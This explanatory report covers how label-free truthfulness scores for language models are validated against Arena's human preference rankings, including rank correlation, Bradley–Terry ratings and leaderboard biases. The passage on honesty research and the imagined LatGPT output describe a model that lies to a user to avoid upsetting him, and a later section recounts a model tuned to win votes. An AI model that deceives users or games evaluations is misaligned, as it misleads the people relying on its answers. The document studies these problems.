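# How well label-free truthfulness scores for language models match human preference rankings

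## What is compared, and why

A label-free truthfulness score is meant to measure how truthful a language model is without using correct answers or human ratings. A human preference ranking orders models by people's votes between pairs of answers. Researchers who propose a label-free score often test it by checking whether it ranks models in roughly the same order as the voters do.

These scores are tested indirectly, against human preference rankings, because they are meant for questions that have no answer key. Anyone with a key can count errors in arithmetic or trivia, but none exists for whether a philosophical argument holds or which line of research is more promising. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, a research post from the Anthropic AI Safety Fellows program, considers several definitions of truth, including predictive power over future observations and alignment with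 some fundamental reality, and finds them all hard to apply at scale. The post argues that truth-seeking matters most in areas like philosophy and conceptual research, where there is no obvious standard for checking a score.

People's votes are the convenient stand-in. The best-known collection belongs to Arena, a public website earlier called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. Visitors vote between two anonymous answers to their own prompt, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes. By mid-2026 Arena had more than 82 million votes and 10 million monthly users, far more than a research team could gather for one paper. Its ratings, often loosely called Elo, are public and cover most models anyone would want to test.

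Researchers often use Arena scores as a yardstick. *Auto-Arena* (2024), which has models debate one another before a committee of models, calls the scores "a trustworthy indicator of human preferences and general capabilities". *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) uses Arena as its reference "despite its limitations in interpretability, transparency, and reproducibility". The truth-seeking post lists Arena ratings among the "gold-standards" (quotation marks in the original) for its own label-free measures.

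### Truthfulness, honesty, factuality and truth-seeking

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) defines an answer as truthful if and only if it avoids asserting a false statement. The standard is literal truth about the real world, so "Libras have friendly personalities" counts as false. "No comment" counts as truthful, so a model could get a perfect truthfulness score by refusing every question. The paper therefore also scores whether answers are informative, and compares the two measures to precision and recall.

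Honesty is the match between what a model says and what it believes, so far as it has beliefs. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures this by comparing a model's statement S with its belief B. It defines accuracy as the match between B and the truth T. Truthfulness, as Lin and colleagues define it, is the match between S and T and needs no notion of belief. To find B, Ren and colleagues asked the model about a fact several times in neutral terms, and recorded "no belief" if the answers were inconsistent. To find S, they asked again in a setting that gave the model a reason to lie.

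Across 27 models, accuracy rose consistently with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87, on a scale explained below), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60). A label-free score that rises with model size therefore behaves like a measure of accuracy, even if it is called a measure of honesty.

Definitions of lying vary too. Ren and colleagues require an intent to make someone believe the falsehood. In its research on honesty, Anthropic counts any statement the model believes to be false as a lie. *Truthful AI* (2021) describes AI "lies" as "falsehoods that are actively selected for", without mentioning belief.

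Factuality is narrower. It is the share of an answer's checkable claims that are true, or the average probability that they are true. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) ties it to "verifiable information from credible sources on the internet". In Arena's method, software splits an answer into single claims, search agents estimate the probability that each is true, and the average is the answer's factuality. The search agents assess the claim that the US president is 82 years old, but not the claim that the president is doing a good job, because no source could settle it. Excluding such claims removes much of what makes a question open-ended.

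Truth-seeking is a model's ability to revise its own initial beliefs towards the truth by reasoning and evidence. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* separates it from honesty with an imaginary case. The year is 1543, and someone asks LatGPT, a chatbot trained on vast amounts of church text, whether Copernicus is right that the Earth goes round the Sun. The post gives three possible outputs, each with the model's private reasoning:

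- **Dishonest.** The reasoning concludes that heliocentrism is probably correct, but that the user is a clergyman and would be angry to hear it. The answer is that heliocentrism is false.
- **Honest but not truth-seeking.** The reasoning notes that heliocentrism contradicts the Pope and infers that it is false. The answer is that heliocentrism is false.
- **Honest and truth-seeking.** The reasoning notes the same contradiction, but treats astronomical data as a better source than the Pope and observes that the theory explains past data better. The answer is that heliocentrism might be true, depending on how well it predicts future observations.

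A dishonest output and an honest but mistaken one can end in the same false sentence, so someone who reads only final answers cannot tell a lie from a sincere mistake. A truthfulness test would fail both, but it would pass a hedged answer that asserts nothing false. A factuality check based on the credible sources of 1543 would probably have approved the claim that heliocentrism is false.

Published scores do not always fit under one of these terms. *Gym-Like Environment for LM Truth-Seeking*, a companion to the Copernicus post, groups several different measurements under truth-seeking, including accuracy against known outcomes, consistency between a model's answers, and whether the model's changes of belief are predictable. Readers of any validation therefore need to check what was computed before relying on the score's name.

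### Scores with and without an answer key

TruthfulQA is now mainly of historical interest, but it shows what a labelled test involves. Lin and colleagues wrote 817 questions in 38 categories that some people would get wrong because of a common misconception. They gave each question true and false reference answers and a supporting source. The best model of the time, a version of GPT-3, was truthful on 58% of questions, against 94% for a human participant, and larger models generally did worse than smaller ones in the same family. Ren and colleagues note that still larger models have since reversed that trend. An outside validator who checked 100 of the questions disagreed with the reference answers on 7% of them, though Lin and colleagues suspected that some of these disagreements were the validator's own mistakes.

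Researchers compute a label-free score without an answer key, but they may still use labels afterwards to test whether it works.

Many label-free methods score a single answer, usually to warn a user that it may be wrong. *TruthTorchLM* (Yaldiz, Bakman et al., 2025) collects more than 30 methods for predicting whether an answer is true, most of which need no labels. For example, semantic entropy samples several answers to one question, groups them by meaning and measures how widely they are spread across the groups. Self-detection rewords the question and checks whether the answer changes. P(True) asks the model whether its own answer is true and measures the probability it gives to "true".

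Yaldiz and colleagues then tested the methods against known answers. They measured how often a correct answer scored higher than a wrong one, where guessing would give 0.5. With a small Llama 3 model, semantic entropy reached 0.80 on trivia and 0.70 on school mathematics, while self-detection reached 0.78 on trivia but only 0.56 on mathematics. These methods can help flag answers that may be wrong, but they are far from reliable enough to settle whether any one answer is correct.

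Such methods also transfer poorly to comparing models. A model that repeats the same falsehood every time is perfectly consistent, so it would score better than one that alternates between a falsehood and the truth. Asking more models does not remove the problem. *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning* reports that, on several question-answering and forecasting tasks, models often agree because they make the same mistakes.

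The scores compared here rank whole models. Researchers ask many models the same questions, compute one score for each model from its answers, and sort the models by score. Some scores measure how well a model's answers predict one another. The truth-seeking post took this idea from *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) and extended it from yes/no questions to free text. Other scores measure how much a model's answers help predict other models' answers, as in the peer prediction method of *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026).

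### Judge models and log-probability

Both methods need a judge model, a language model that scores other models' answers. Judges work in two different ways.

The more familiar way is to ask a language model which of two answers is better, or how many points an answer deserves. Apartsin and Aperstein (2026), in *CoEval*, rank models this way without human labels, and list the known faults of such judges, which tend to favour the answer shown first, longer answers, and answers from their own model family. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, estimate how well each judge separates good models from bad ones and give more weight to the judges that do it better. They caution that this ability is measured against the ranking their method learns, not against objective correctness, so a label-free ranking does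 not necessarily measure truthfulness.

The other way is to use the probabilities the judge assigns to the text instead of its stated opinions. A language model reads text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Suppose an answer has three tokens, and the judge gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25. The probability of the whole answer is their product, 0.1. These products become very small for long texts, so researchers add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. The log-probability of this answer is the natural logarithm of 0.1, or about −2.3. A value closer to zero means the text was more predictable to the judge. Each extra token lowers the total, so a fair comparison has to account for length.

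Text can be easy to predict and still be false. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 model replied that you will have seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues use the term "imitative falsehoods" for false answers that are likely because people often write them. A judge trained on similar text would presumably also find the superstition easy to predict. Label-free scores therefore measure how one answer relates to another. Qiu and colleagues, for example, take the judge's log-probability for one model's answer after the judge has seen a second model's answer, and subtract its log-probability for the first answer without seeing the second. If the probability rises from 0.1 to 0.4, the second model is credited with a gain of the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.4. This method needs probabilities only from the judge, so the models being tested only have to supply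 text.

### Rank correlation

Log-probabilities and Arena ratings are on unrelated scales, so researchers usually compare the orders that they produce. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ (rho), which runs from −1 for reversed orders to 1 for identical ones. Here is an invented example with four models:

| Model | Arena rating | Rank by votes | Label-free score | Rank by score | Difference d | d² |
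|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1500 | 1 | −1.9 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| B | 1460 | 2 | −1.7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1400 | 3 | −2.4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 1310 | 4 | −3.0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

With n models and no ties, ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)). The squared differences add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. One badly misplaced model can lower ρ sharply. If the score had ranked B, C and D in the same order as the voters but put A last, the sum would have been 12 and ρ would have been −0.2.

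A high ρ from only a few models also means little. Four models can be ranked in 24 orders, and four of those orders (the voters' own, and the three that swap one pair of neighbours) give a ρ of 0.8 or more. A random ranking would therefore reach 0.8 one time in six. *Auto-Arena* reports a ρ of 0.92 with Arena on nine models, which is much harder to reach by chance.

Some papers report Kendall's tau instead. Tau is the number of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, all divided by the total number of pairs. In the table, the rankings agree on five of the six pairs, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67, compared with a ρ of 0.8. Tau is usually lower than ρ on the same data, so a tau from one paper is not directly comparable with a ρ from another. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) found an average tau of 0.48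 between Arena's text ranking and rankings made by comparing every model with one fixed opponent. *League of LLMs* (2025), in which models evaluate one another, reports a ρ of 0.71 between its mathematics ranking and Arena's. The difference between these two figures is partly due to the different formulas.

### The chain of inference

A validation against human votes asks the reader to accept an argument in three steps:

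1. The label-free score agrees with the human preference ranking.
2. The human preference ranking reflects truth.
3. Therefore the label-free score reflects truth.

The rank correlation is evidence for the first step only. The second step is a claim about voters, which agreement between score and ranking cannot test. It has some plausibility, since people presumably prefer a right answer to a wrong one when they can tell the difference. But *Auto-Arena* trusts Arena as a guide to preferences and general capabilities, which are not the same as truth. Arena itself warns that checking claims by hand is slow, so votes may not always register factual errors. Voters may also believe something false, as LatGPT's clergyman might well have voted for the answer that heliocentrism is false. Even if both steps hold to a fair degree, the conclusion can fail, because the score may track some part of the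 ranking that is unrelated to truth.

When an answer key exists, researchers can check scores against it instead of against human votes. Apartsin and Aperstein did this with CoEval, whose ranking of thirteen models correlated with the correct order at ρ = 0.95. This check avoids the second step, but it covers only questions whose answers are already known.

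## How pairwise votes become a ranking of models

Visitors to Arena vote on one pair of answers at a time rather than ranking the models directly. Arena then gives each model a single rating, choosing the ratings that together best fit the votes.

### From a prompt to a vote

A battle begins when a visitor types a prompt. Two models chosen by the platform answer it side by side under the labels "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor may continue the conversation with both before voting for one of the models, a tie or "both are bad". The site then reveals the names and draws two new models for the next prompt, as Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* describes. Only blind votes count. Arena's *FAQ* excludes any vote cast after the names appear and every vote from the side-by-side mode, in which visitors pick the models.

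Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) set out the method in *Chatbot Arena*. They chose pairwise votes because a crowd of strangers will not share a grading scale. Later evidence supports that choice, as voters became harder to satisfy without changing their minds about which model was better. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* tracked 1.26 million votes on pairs of models whose versions never changed. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend.

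Arena discards some votes before it computes the ranking. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, a classifier removes conversations in which users try to find out which model is answering (under 4% of votes), and a cap on very common prompts removes about 10%. Since September 2025, Arena has also dropped votes from people whose choices look arbitrary. Chiang and colleagues had tested an early filter of this sort, which compared each user's votes with earlier votes on the same pairs, on 25 users who had typed things like "hi" a hundred times and 25 ordinary users. The stricter setting caught 13 of the first group and wrongly flagged one ordinary user.

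Since March 2026, Arena has turned 10% of its one-model chats into battles, and since May it has counted the resulting votes in its rankings. These votes tend to involve longer and harder prompts than votes from battle mode.

### The Bradley–Terry model

The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, gives each competitor one number for its strength and assumes that only the difference between two strengths matters. On the scale that Arena uses, with ratings R, the formula is:

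P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

Two models with equal ratings each have a 0.5 probability of winning, and a 400-point lead gives the higher-rated model ten-to-one odds of winning. Statisticians usually write the same formula in base e, as 1 / (1 + e^(−(β_A − β_B))). One unit of β equals 400/ln 10, or about 173.7 rating points.

To find the ratings, suppose that battle i ends with y_i = 1 if the left-hand model won and y_i = 0 if it lost, and let p_i be the probability of a left-hand win under some proposed set of ratings. The log-likelihood of all the votes is:

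log L = Σ [y_i log p_i + (1 − y_i) log(1 − p_i)]

Software searches for the ratings that maximize this sum. This is an ordinary logistic regression in which each battle is a row of data, with a 1 in the left-hand model's column, a −1 in the right-hand model's column and zeros everywhere else.

Adding 100 points to every model's rating changes none of the predictions, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary, and ratings from different sources may not be directly comparable. Arena's *Arena-Rank*, which introduces the open-source code behind the leaderboard, shows a sample fit in which OpenAI's o3 model has a rating of 1079. Arena's *Text Arena* listing for October 2025 gave the same model 1495. The two fits used different votes, but most of the gap of more than 400 points presumably comes from their different zero points.

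### Why a joint fit replaced Elo

The research group LMSYS, which then ran Arena, published the site's first leaderboard in *Chatbot Arena* (May 2023). It used the Elo system from chess, which has the same curve as Bradley–Terry but updates the ratings one game at a time. After each battle, a model's rating changes by K × (S − P), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, P is the win probability implied by the current ratings, and K sets the size of the step. K was 4 in Arena's early code, which *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (bryanyzhu, 2024) explains line by line. When one of two equally rated models won, it therefore gained 2 points and the other lost 2.

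However, the final ratings depend on the order of the battles. Suppose A and B start with equal ratings and A wins 60 battles out of 100. A finishes roughly 17 points behind B if all its wins come first, but roughly 110 points ahead if all its losses come first. Real battles arrive in a more mixed order, but bryanyzhu points to a demonstration in which processing Arena's own votes in reverse order changed the ratings substantially.

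Counting recent results more heavily makes sense for a chess player, who may have improved since last year. A language model with fixed weights does not improve, so last year's votes are as informative about it as today's. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil add, in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, that the Elo score never converges however many votes come in, whereas the joint fit converges if each model's strength is fixed. LMSYS switched to the joint Bradley–Terry fit in December 2023 and reported much steadier ratings and more precise confidence intervals.

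### A worked example

For the same 100 votes, 60 for A and 40 for B, the joint fit ignores the order in which they were cast. With only two models, the best ratings reproduce the observed odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. The gap between their ratings is 400 × log10(1.5), which is about 70 points.

A hundred votes give only a rough estimate of that gap. The standard error of the log-odds is √(1/60 + 1/40), or about 0.204, which is about 35 rating points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so the gap is 70 ± 70 points, and A's lead could be anywhere from almost nothing to 140 points. If 10,000 people vote and again split 60 to 40, the interval is one tenth as wide, at ±7 points.

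Now suppose that B also beats C by 60 votes to 40. Under the model the gaps add, so A leads C by about 141 points. The odds multiply to 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, so A should beat C 69% of the time. This is how Arena can compare two models that have rarely or never been paired.

Real votes between A and C may differ from 69%. Suppose 100 people vote on that pair and split evenly. No set of three ratings can reproduce all three results, so the fit only approximates them. It puts A about 23 points above B and B about 23 points above C, which implies that A beats B only 53% of the time and C 57% of the time. Neither figure matches the votes, but the fit still reproduces each model's total number of wins.

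With so few votes, a mismatch of this kind could be luck. If it persists over thousands of votes, one number per model is too simple a description. C might be good at the things A is bad at, or people might have brought different sorts of prompts to the two pairs. An overall rating averages over whatever visitors happened to ask, and Chiang and colleagues found that topic makes a large difference. They sampled 30 prompts from each of several topics and had GPT-4-Turbo judge the answers of GPT-4 against those of the smaller Llama-2-70b-chat. GPT-4 won 97% of the comparisons on programming games in Python but only 53% on film recommendations.

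### Ties

The Bradley–Terry formula doesn't allow for draws, but two of the four buttons produce one. The usual remedy is to count a tie as half a win for each side by setting y_i to 0.5 in the log-likelihood. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, a collection of 128,287 human comparisons, does this, coding a loss as 0, a tie as 0.5 and a win as 1. Arena's code has traditionally treated "both are bad" as a tie too.

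How ties are counted affects the size of the gaps between models. If 50 more people call A and B a tie, counting each tie as half a win brings A's score to 85 out of 150 and cuts its lead from 70 points to about 47. Leaving the ties out keeps the lead at 70. A and B stay in the same order either way, but the order of a larger field can change if some models tie more often than others. With half-wins, the ratings also depend on voters' standards. As those standards rise and people choose "both are bad" more often instead of picking a winner, the measured gap between two unchanged models shrinks a little, even if the stronger one keeps the same share of the decisive votes.

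*A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) criticises how Arena's method handles ties and models them explicitly. In the Rao–Kupper model of 1967, a long-established way of doing this, one model wins only if it is ahead by more than a certain margin, and anything closer is a tie. This treats a tie as a sign that the two models are similar, but it may often mean only that the prompt was too easy to separate them or so hard that both failed.

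### Which models meet, and how often

If every pair of models met equally often, Arena would use many votes on mismatches whose result is already clear. Chiang and colleagues proposed choosing pairs in proportion to how much one more vote would reduce the uncertainty about that pair. In simulations based on 213,576 real votes, their rule needed 4,400 votes to estimate the win rates between pairs to a given precision, compared with 6,800 for random pairing. The reduction was small for the ratings themselves, from 17,200 votes to 16,400.

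Under an earlier version of Arena's policy, models with higher or more uncertain ratings were more likely to be chosen for battles. *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena's policy since April 2026, makes the chances "typically uniform", with extra battles for new and leading models. At least one of the two models in each battle must be publicly available.

Uneven sampling matters mainly because the Bradley–Terry model is only approximately right, so a model's rating depends partly on its opponents. If Bradley–Terry were exactly right, any mix of opponents would lead to the same ratings in the long run. In the three-model example, extra votes between A and C would pull their ratings closer together. Arena therefore weights each battle in inverse proportion to how often its pair appears. If A has met B 900 times and C 100 times, each vote between A and C counts nine times as much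 as one between A and B. This aims to estimate the ratings that would result if every pair had met equally often.

Weighting makes the estimates less precise when a few votes count heavily. When Arena adopted stronger weighting in July 2025, the intervals widened and more models were tied. University of Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) describes an independent test of the underlying problem. Researchers fitted several rating systems to part of two sets of votes, one of them from Arena, and checked the resulting rankings against the win rates in the rest. Bradley–Terry could be accurate, but only when the models had similar numbers of comparisons. Glicko, which e-sports organisers use, gave the most consistent results when the numbers were uneven.

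### Intervals around the ratings

With hundreds of models and weighted votes, the simple formula from the 60–40 example no longer applies. Arena has used two methods instead.

The bootstrap estimates how much the ratings would vary if the votes were collected again. Software randomly draws a new dataset of the same size from the existing votes, so some votes appear more than once and others not at all. It then refits every rating. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of a model's ratings form its interval. The method needs little theory, but refitting the ratings so many times takes a lot of computing.

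The sandwich estimator gives a similar result from a single fit. It is named for its formula, H⁻¹GH⁻¹, in which G sits between two copies of H⁻¹. H measures how sharply the fit worsens as the ratings move away from their best values, and G measures how much battles vary in the direction and size of their effect on the ratings. If the Bradley–Terry model were exactly true and the votes unweighted, G would equal H and the formula would reduce to the textbook one, H⁻¹. Estimating G and H separately gives valid intervals even when the model is wrong, but the intervals are then for the best-fitting ratings, not any true strength.

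Chiang and colleagues preferred the sandwich estimator to the bootstrap because it gave narrower confidence intervals on large samples. But the public leaderboard kept using the bootstrap until July 2025, when Arena found that the two methods agreed closely and switched to the sandwich estimator.

The simple formula is still useful as a rough check. The October 2025 listing gave o3 an interval of ±27 points on 635 votes, and the formula gives the same interval for 635 votes split evenly between two models. Arena requires at least 1,000 votes before a model joins the leaderboard. By the same formula, that means an interval of about ±22 points, which is more than the 20 points between the first and fifth models in November 2026.

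### From ratings to ranks

Sorting by rating gives every model its own rank, even where the data are too imprecise to separate neighbours. Arena now shows this raw rank together with a "rank spread", which *LMArena's Ranking Method* defines using the models' intervals. The spread runs from a model's best possible rank to its worst. The best is 1 plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above that model's interval, and the worst is 1 plus the number of other models whose upper limit is above that model's lower limit.

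The sample fit in *Arena-Rank* shows how this works. These are the first seven models:

| Model | Rating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1124 | 1118 to 1131 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro preview (March) | 1098 | 1082 to 1114 |
| Grok 4 | 1093 | 1078 to 1108 |
| o3 | 1079 | 1073 to 1086 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 1078 | 1071 to 1085 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro preview (May) | 1075 | 1065 to 1085 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 1074 | 1067 to 1082 |

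No other model's interval reaches Gemini 2.5 Pro's, so Gemini 2.5 Pro can only rank first. The March preview of the same model has a raw rank of 2, which is also its best possible rank. Grok 4, o3, ChatGPT-4o and the May preview all have upper limits above the March preview's lower limit of 1082, while DeepSeek R1's upper limit, before rounding, is just below that limit. The March preview's rank spread is therefore 2 to 6.

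Arena previously showed only the best possible rank, as Chiang and colleagues had proposed. This favoured models with few votes, because fewer votes give a wider interval, which overlaps with more of the models above it. In October 2025, o3, with 635 votes, shared first place with a version of Claude Opus 4.1. Anyone who validates a score against an old copy of the leaderboard should therefore compute ranks from the ratings rather than copy the rank column.

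### Style control

People may vote for an answer partly because it is long or neatly formatted. Style control estimates how much these features affect the votes and removes that amount from the ratings. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, do this by adding terms to the regression:

log-odds that the left-hand model wins = β_left − β_right + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

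The four z's describe how the two answers differ in length, headers, bold text and lists, each relative to the total. For length, z is the left-hand answer's length minus the right-hand answer's, divided by the sum of the two. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by only 0.02 on this measure, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. The regression estimates the β's together with the γ's, which measure the effect of style. The new β's describe how the models would compare if their answers had the same length and formatting.

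Suppose, for illustration, that the estimated γ for length is 0.4. Model A always writes 600 tokens and B always writes 200, so z is 0.5 and length adds 0.2 to A's log-odds, or about 35 points. If A wins 60% of the votes, length accounts for half of its 70-point lead. The effect of length cannot be estimated from A and B alone, because their lengths never vary. Estimating it requires other battles, in which the same models sometimes write more and sometimes less.

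In the real data, length mattered far more than formatting. Li and colleagues warn that their analysis is observational. A worked explanation makes an answer to a reasoning question longer and may also make it better, and the regression cannot fully separate the effect of length from the effect of quality. Style control can therefore remove some credit for real quality along with credit for padding.

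Arena has since used the same technique to correct for other distortions. In battles that began as one-model chats, voters favoured the answer on the left and also favoured models from the company whose model they had just been talking to. Arena added one term to the regression for each effect.

### The leaderboard today

On 22 November 2026, Arena's text leaderboard covered 427 models and 9,241,799 votes. In January 2024, Chiang and colleagues had about 240,000 votes on roughly 50 models. Arena advertises a total of more than 82 million votes, which includes its other leaderboards, such as those for images and video.

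Style control is the default on the text leaderboard, but not on every leaderboard. Arena launched a leaderboard for models with web search in August 2025, but soon returned it to plain Bradley–Terry ratings because style affected the votes differently there. A separate setting, off by default, combines the votes with automated fact-checking. Visitors can also restrict the ranking to a category of prompts, such as "hard" (about a third of all prompts) or "expert" (5.5%). Arena's *Product Changelog* also lists AutoEvals, which since July 2026 have ranked models using reward models (models trained to predict people's preferences) instead of live votes. Two reported correlations "with Arena" may therefore be based on quite different rankings, so researchers who validate a score against Arena should report the leaderboard, category, style setting and date they used.

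The differences at the top are small. Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 1,520. A 7-point gap means that voters should prefer the leader 51% of the time. They should prefer it 55% of the time over the model in fifteenth place, which has 1,493 points, and 78% of the time over Granite 4.1 8B, a small model with 1,305. Spearman's ρ is calculated from ranks, not the size of these gaps, so swapping the top two models lowers a label-free score's correlation as much as swapping two neighbours that voters can easily tell apart.

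### The 2024 check against experts

This statistical work takes the votes as given, but Chiang and colleagues also checked them. They took 160 random battles in which GPT-4-Turbo faced a weaker model, Llama-2-13B or GPT-3.5-Turbo, and had graduate students at Berkeley judge the answers again. These experts did not know which model had written which answer. They checked facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each comparison.

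| | Battles against Llama-2-13B | Battles against GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd agrees with expert 1 | 72.8% | 73.8% |
| Crowd agrees with expert 2 | 77.8% | 83.1% |
| The two experts agree | 89.8% | 79.4% |
| GPT-4-Turbo's win rate, crowd | 81.2% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4-Turbo's win rate, expert 1 | 89.4% | 82.5% |
| GPT-4-Turbo's win rate, expert 2 | 86.9% | 89.4% |

Chiang and colleagues concluded that the votes were of decent quality. They attributed most disagreement between experts to prompts with no single right answer, and the crowd's lower agreement mainly to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

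The agreement rates are less impressive than they look, because GPT-4-Turbo won most of these battles whoever was judging. If the crowd and the first expert had voted independently on the Llama battles, each favouring GPT-4-Turbo at the rate in the table, they would have agreed by chance about 75% of the time, leaving ties aside. This is slightly higher than their actual agreement rate of 72.8%. In the other three comparisons between crowd and expert, agreement was 5 to 12 percentage points higher than chance.

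The win rates are better evidence for the ranking. The crowd and both experts put GPT-4-Turbo well ahead of both opponents, so careless votes narrowed the gap without reversing the order. On the rating scale, the crowd's votes in the Llama battles give it a lead of about 250 points, and the experts' votes give it leads of about 330 and 370. A lead that large can survive many careless votes, but a few overlooked errors could decide the order of two closely matched models, and the experts did not judge any such pair.

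## Biases in human preference rankings and how they show

Errors in a human preference ranking can come from careless voting, from the choice of models and versions before voting starts, and from changes in voters and their prompts over time. When the ranking is used to validate a label-free truthfulness score, random errors weaken the correlation between the two, but errors that push both in the same direction create a correlation unrelated to truth.

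### Picking the best of several variants

Companies can test unreleased models on Arena under anonymous labels, see the ratings privately and then decide what to release. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on about 2 million battles between January 2024 and April 2025. They counted 10 private variants from Google, none from academic laboratories, and 27 from Meta shortly before it released its Llama 4 models. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which enters its own models on Arena.

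Choosing the best result inflates a rating even if every variant is equally good. Suppose a company enters several copies of one model and each receives 1,000 votes. By the rough formula for an even split, each rating has a standard error of about 11 points. The copies' ratings scatter around the same true value, and the company reports the highest. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the expected inflation is the standard error times a factor that grows slowly with the number of copies:

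| Copies | Factor | Inflation with 1,000 votes each | Inflation with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 14 |

With 27 copies and 1,000 votes each, luck alone inflates the winning copy's score by an expected 22 points, more than the 20 points that separated the first and fifth models in November 2026. This inflation shrinks as new votes arrive, because the copy was selected on its old votes only. If it keeps its 1,000 votes and collects 9,000 more, the expected inflation falls to about 2 points.

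Singh and colleagues also tried this on the live site. They entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B, which received ratings of 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. They then entered two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both candidates for release, which received 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

Arena replied that the intervals of the identical copies overlap, so the difference is ordinary statistical noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a company that is allowed to choose the better of two noisy results gains from the noise. The 38-point gap between the larger models is a little over two standard errors, so it probably includes a real difference in what voters like, which more votes would not remove.

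The two sides disagree most about the size of the effect. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a simulated gain of about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 points for twenty in another. The gain depends almost entirely on the assumed spread between variants. By the same normal-distribution arithmetic, the first gain requires a standard deviation of about 65 points between variants, and the second about 27. Arena objected that the spread was arbitrary and estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The table gives 14 points for that case, so Arena's estimate looks about right for variants whose scores differ only by chance.

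Arena attributes any larger gain to real improvement and considers it a benefit of testing that companies can find their best model. This is reasonable if "best" means the model people prefer. But preference isn't enough to validate a truthfulness score, because the variant that wins the most votes may be no more truthful than the ones the company discarded.

### The Llama 4 episode

In April 2025 a Meta model called Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental reached second place on Arena, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta had labelled it experimental, but many people assumed it was the released model, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. The released version was more concise and lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the leaderboard version.

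Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles. According to The Decoder (2025), Arena said Meta should have made clearer that this was a "customized model to optimize for human preference". Neowin reported that the unmodified Maverick ranked below months-old rivals when Arena tested it. A Meta executive denied that the company had manipulated its benchmark scores. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, later said on a podcast that it had been "relatively easy for our team to tune a version" that could be near the top (quoted in Willison, 2025). He added that the released model was not tuned this way.

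Pairing a label-free score for the released Maverick with the rating of the experimental version would compare two different models. The simplest way to avoid this is to match the full version name, including any date, and to exclude any model whose leaderboard version is unavailable for testing.

### Unequal exposure and access to data

Some models also appeared in many more battles than others. Singh and colleagues found that an OpenAI or Google model could take part in up to 34% of a day's battles, while no model from the smaller company Reka exceeded 3.3%. Arena says it shows the best models more often to improve the experience for visitors. Extra battles narrow the interval around a model's rating but don't necessarily raise the rating, particularly now that Arena reweights the votes.

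They also give the company more prompts to learn from. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of Arena's data and Google 19.2%. Arena disputed an 8.8% figure for open models and put their share at 40.9%. The disagreement is mostly about definitions. Singh and colleagues assign 8.9% to fully open-source models and another 29.7% to models that publish only their weights, for a total of 38.6%.

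Past prompts are useful because visitors submit some of them again. Of the prompts Cohere received from Arena in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. To estimate how much training on such data could help, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model on mixtures containing different amounts of Arena data. They compared each copy with Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena, and had another language model choose the better answer. They also tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

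| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Arena objected that a fixed test with a machine judge does not show what would happen with live voters, and the size of the gain may well differ with them. Still, the experiment shows that a model can become much better at winning this kind of comparison without knowing more. A validator can check for this in a real model by comparing the model's Arena rank with its rank on knowledge tests. A much better Arena rank suggests tuning for preference, though it could also reflect real strengths that those tests miss, such as good writing.

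### What Arena changed

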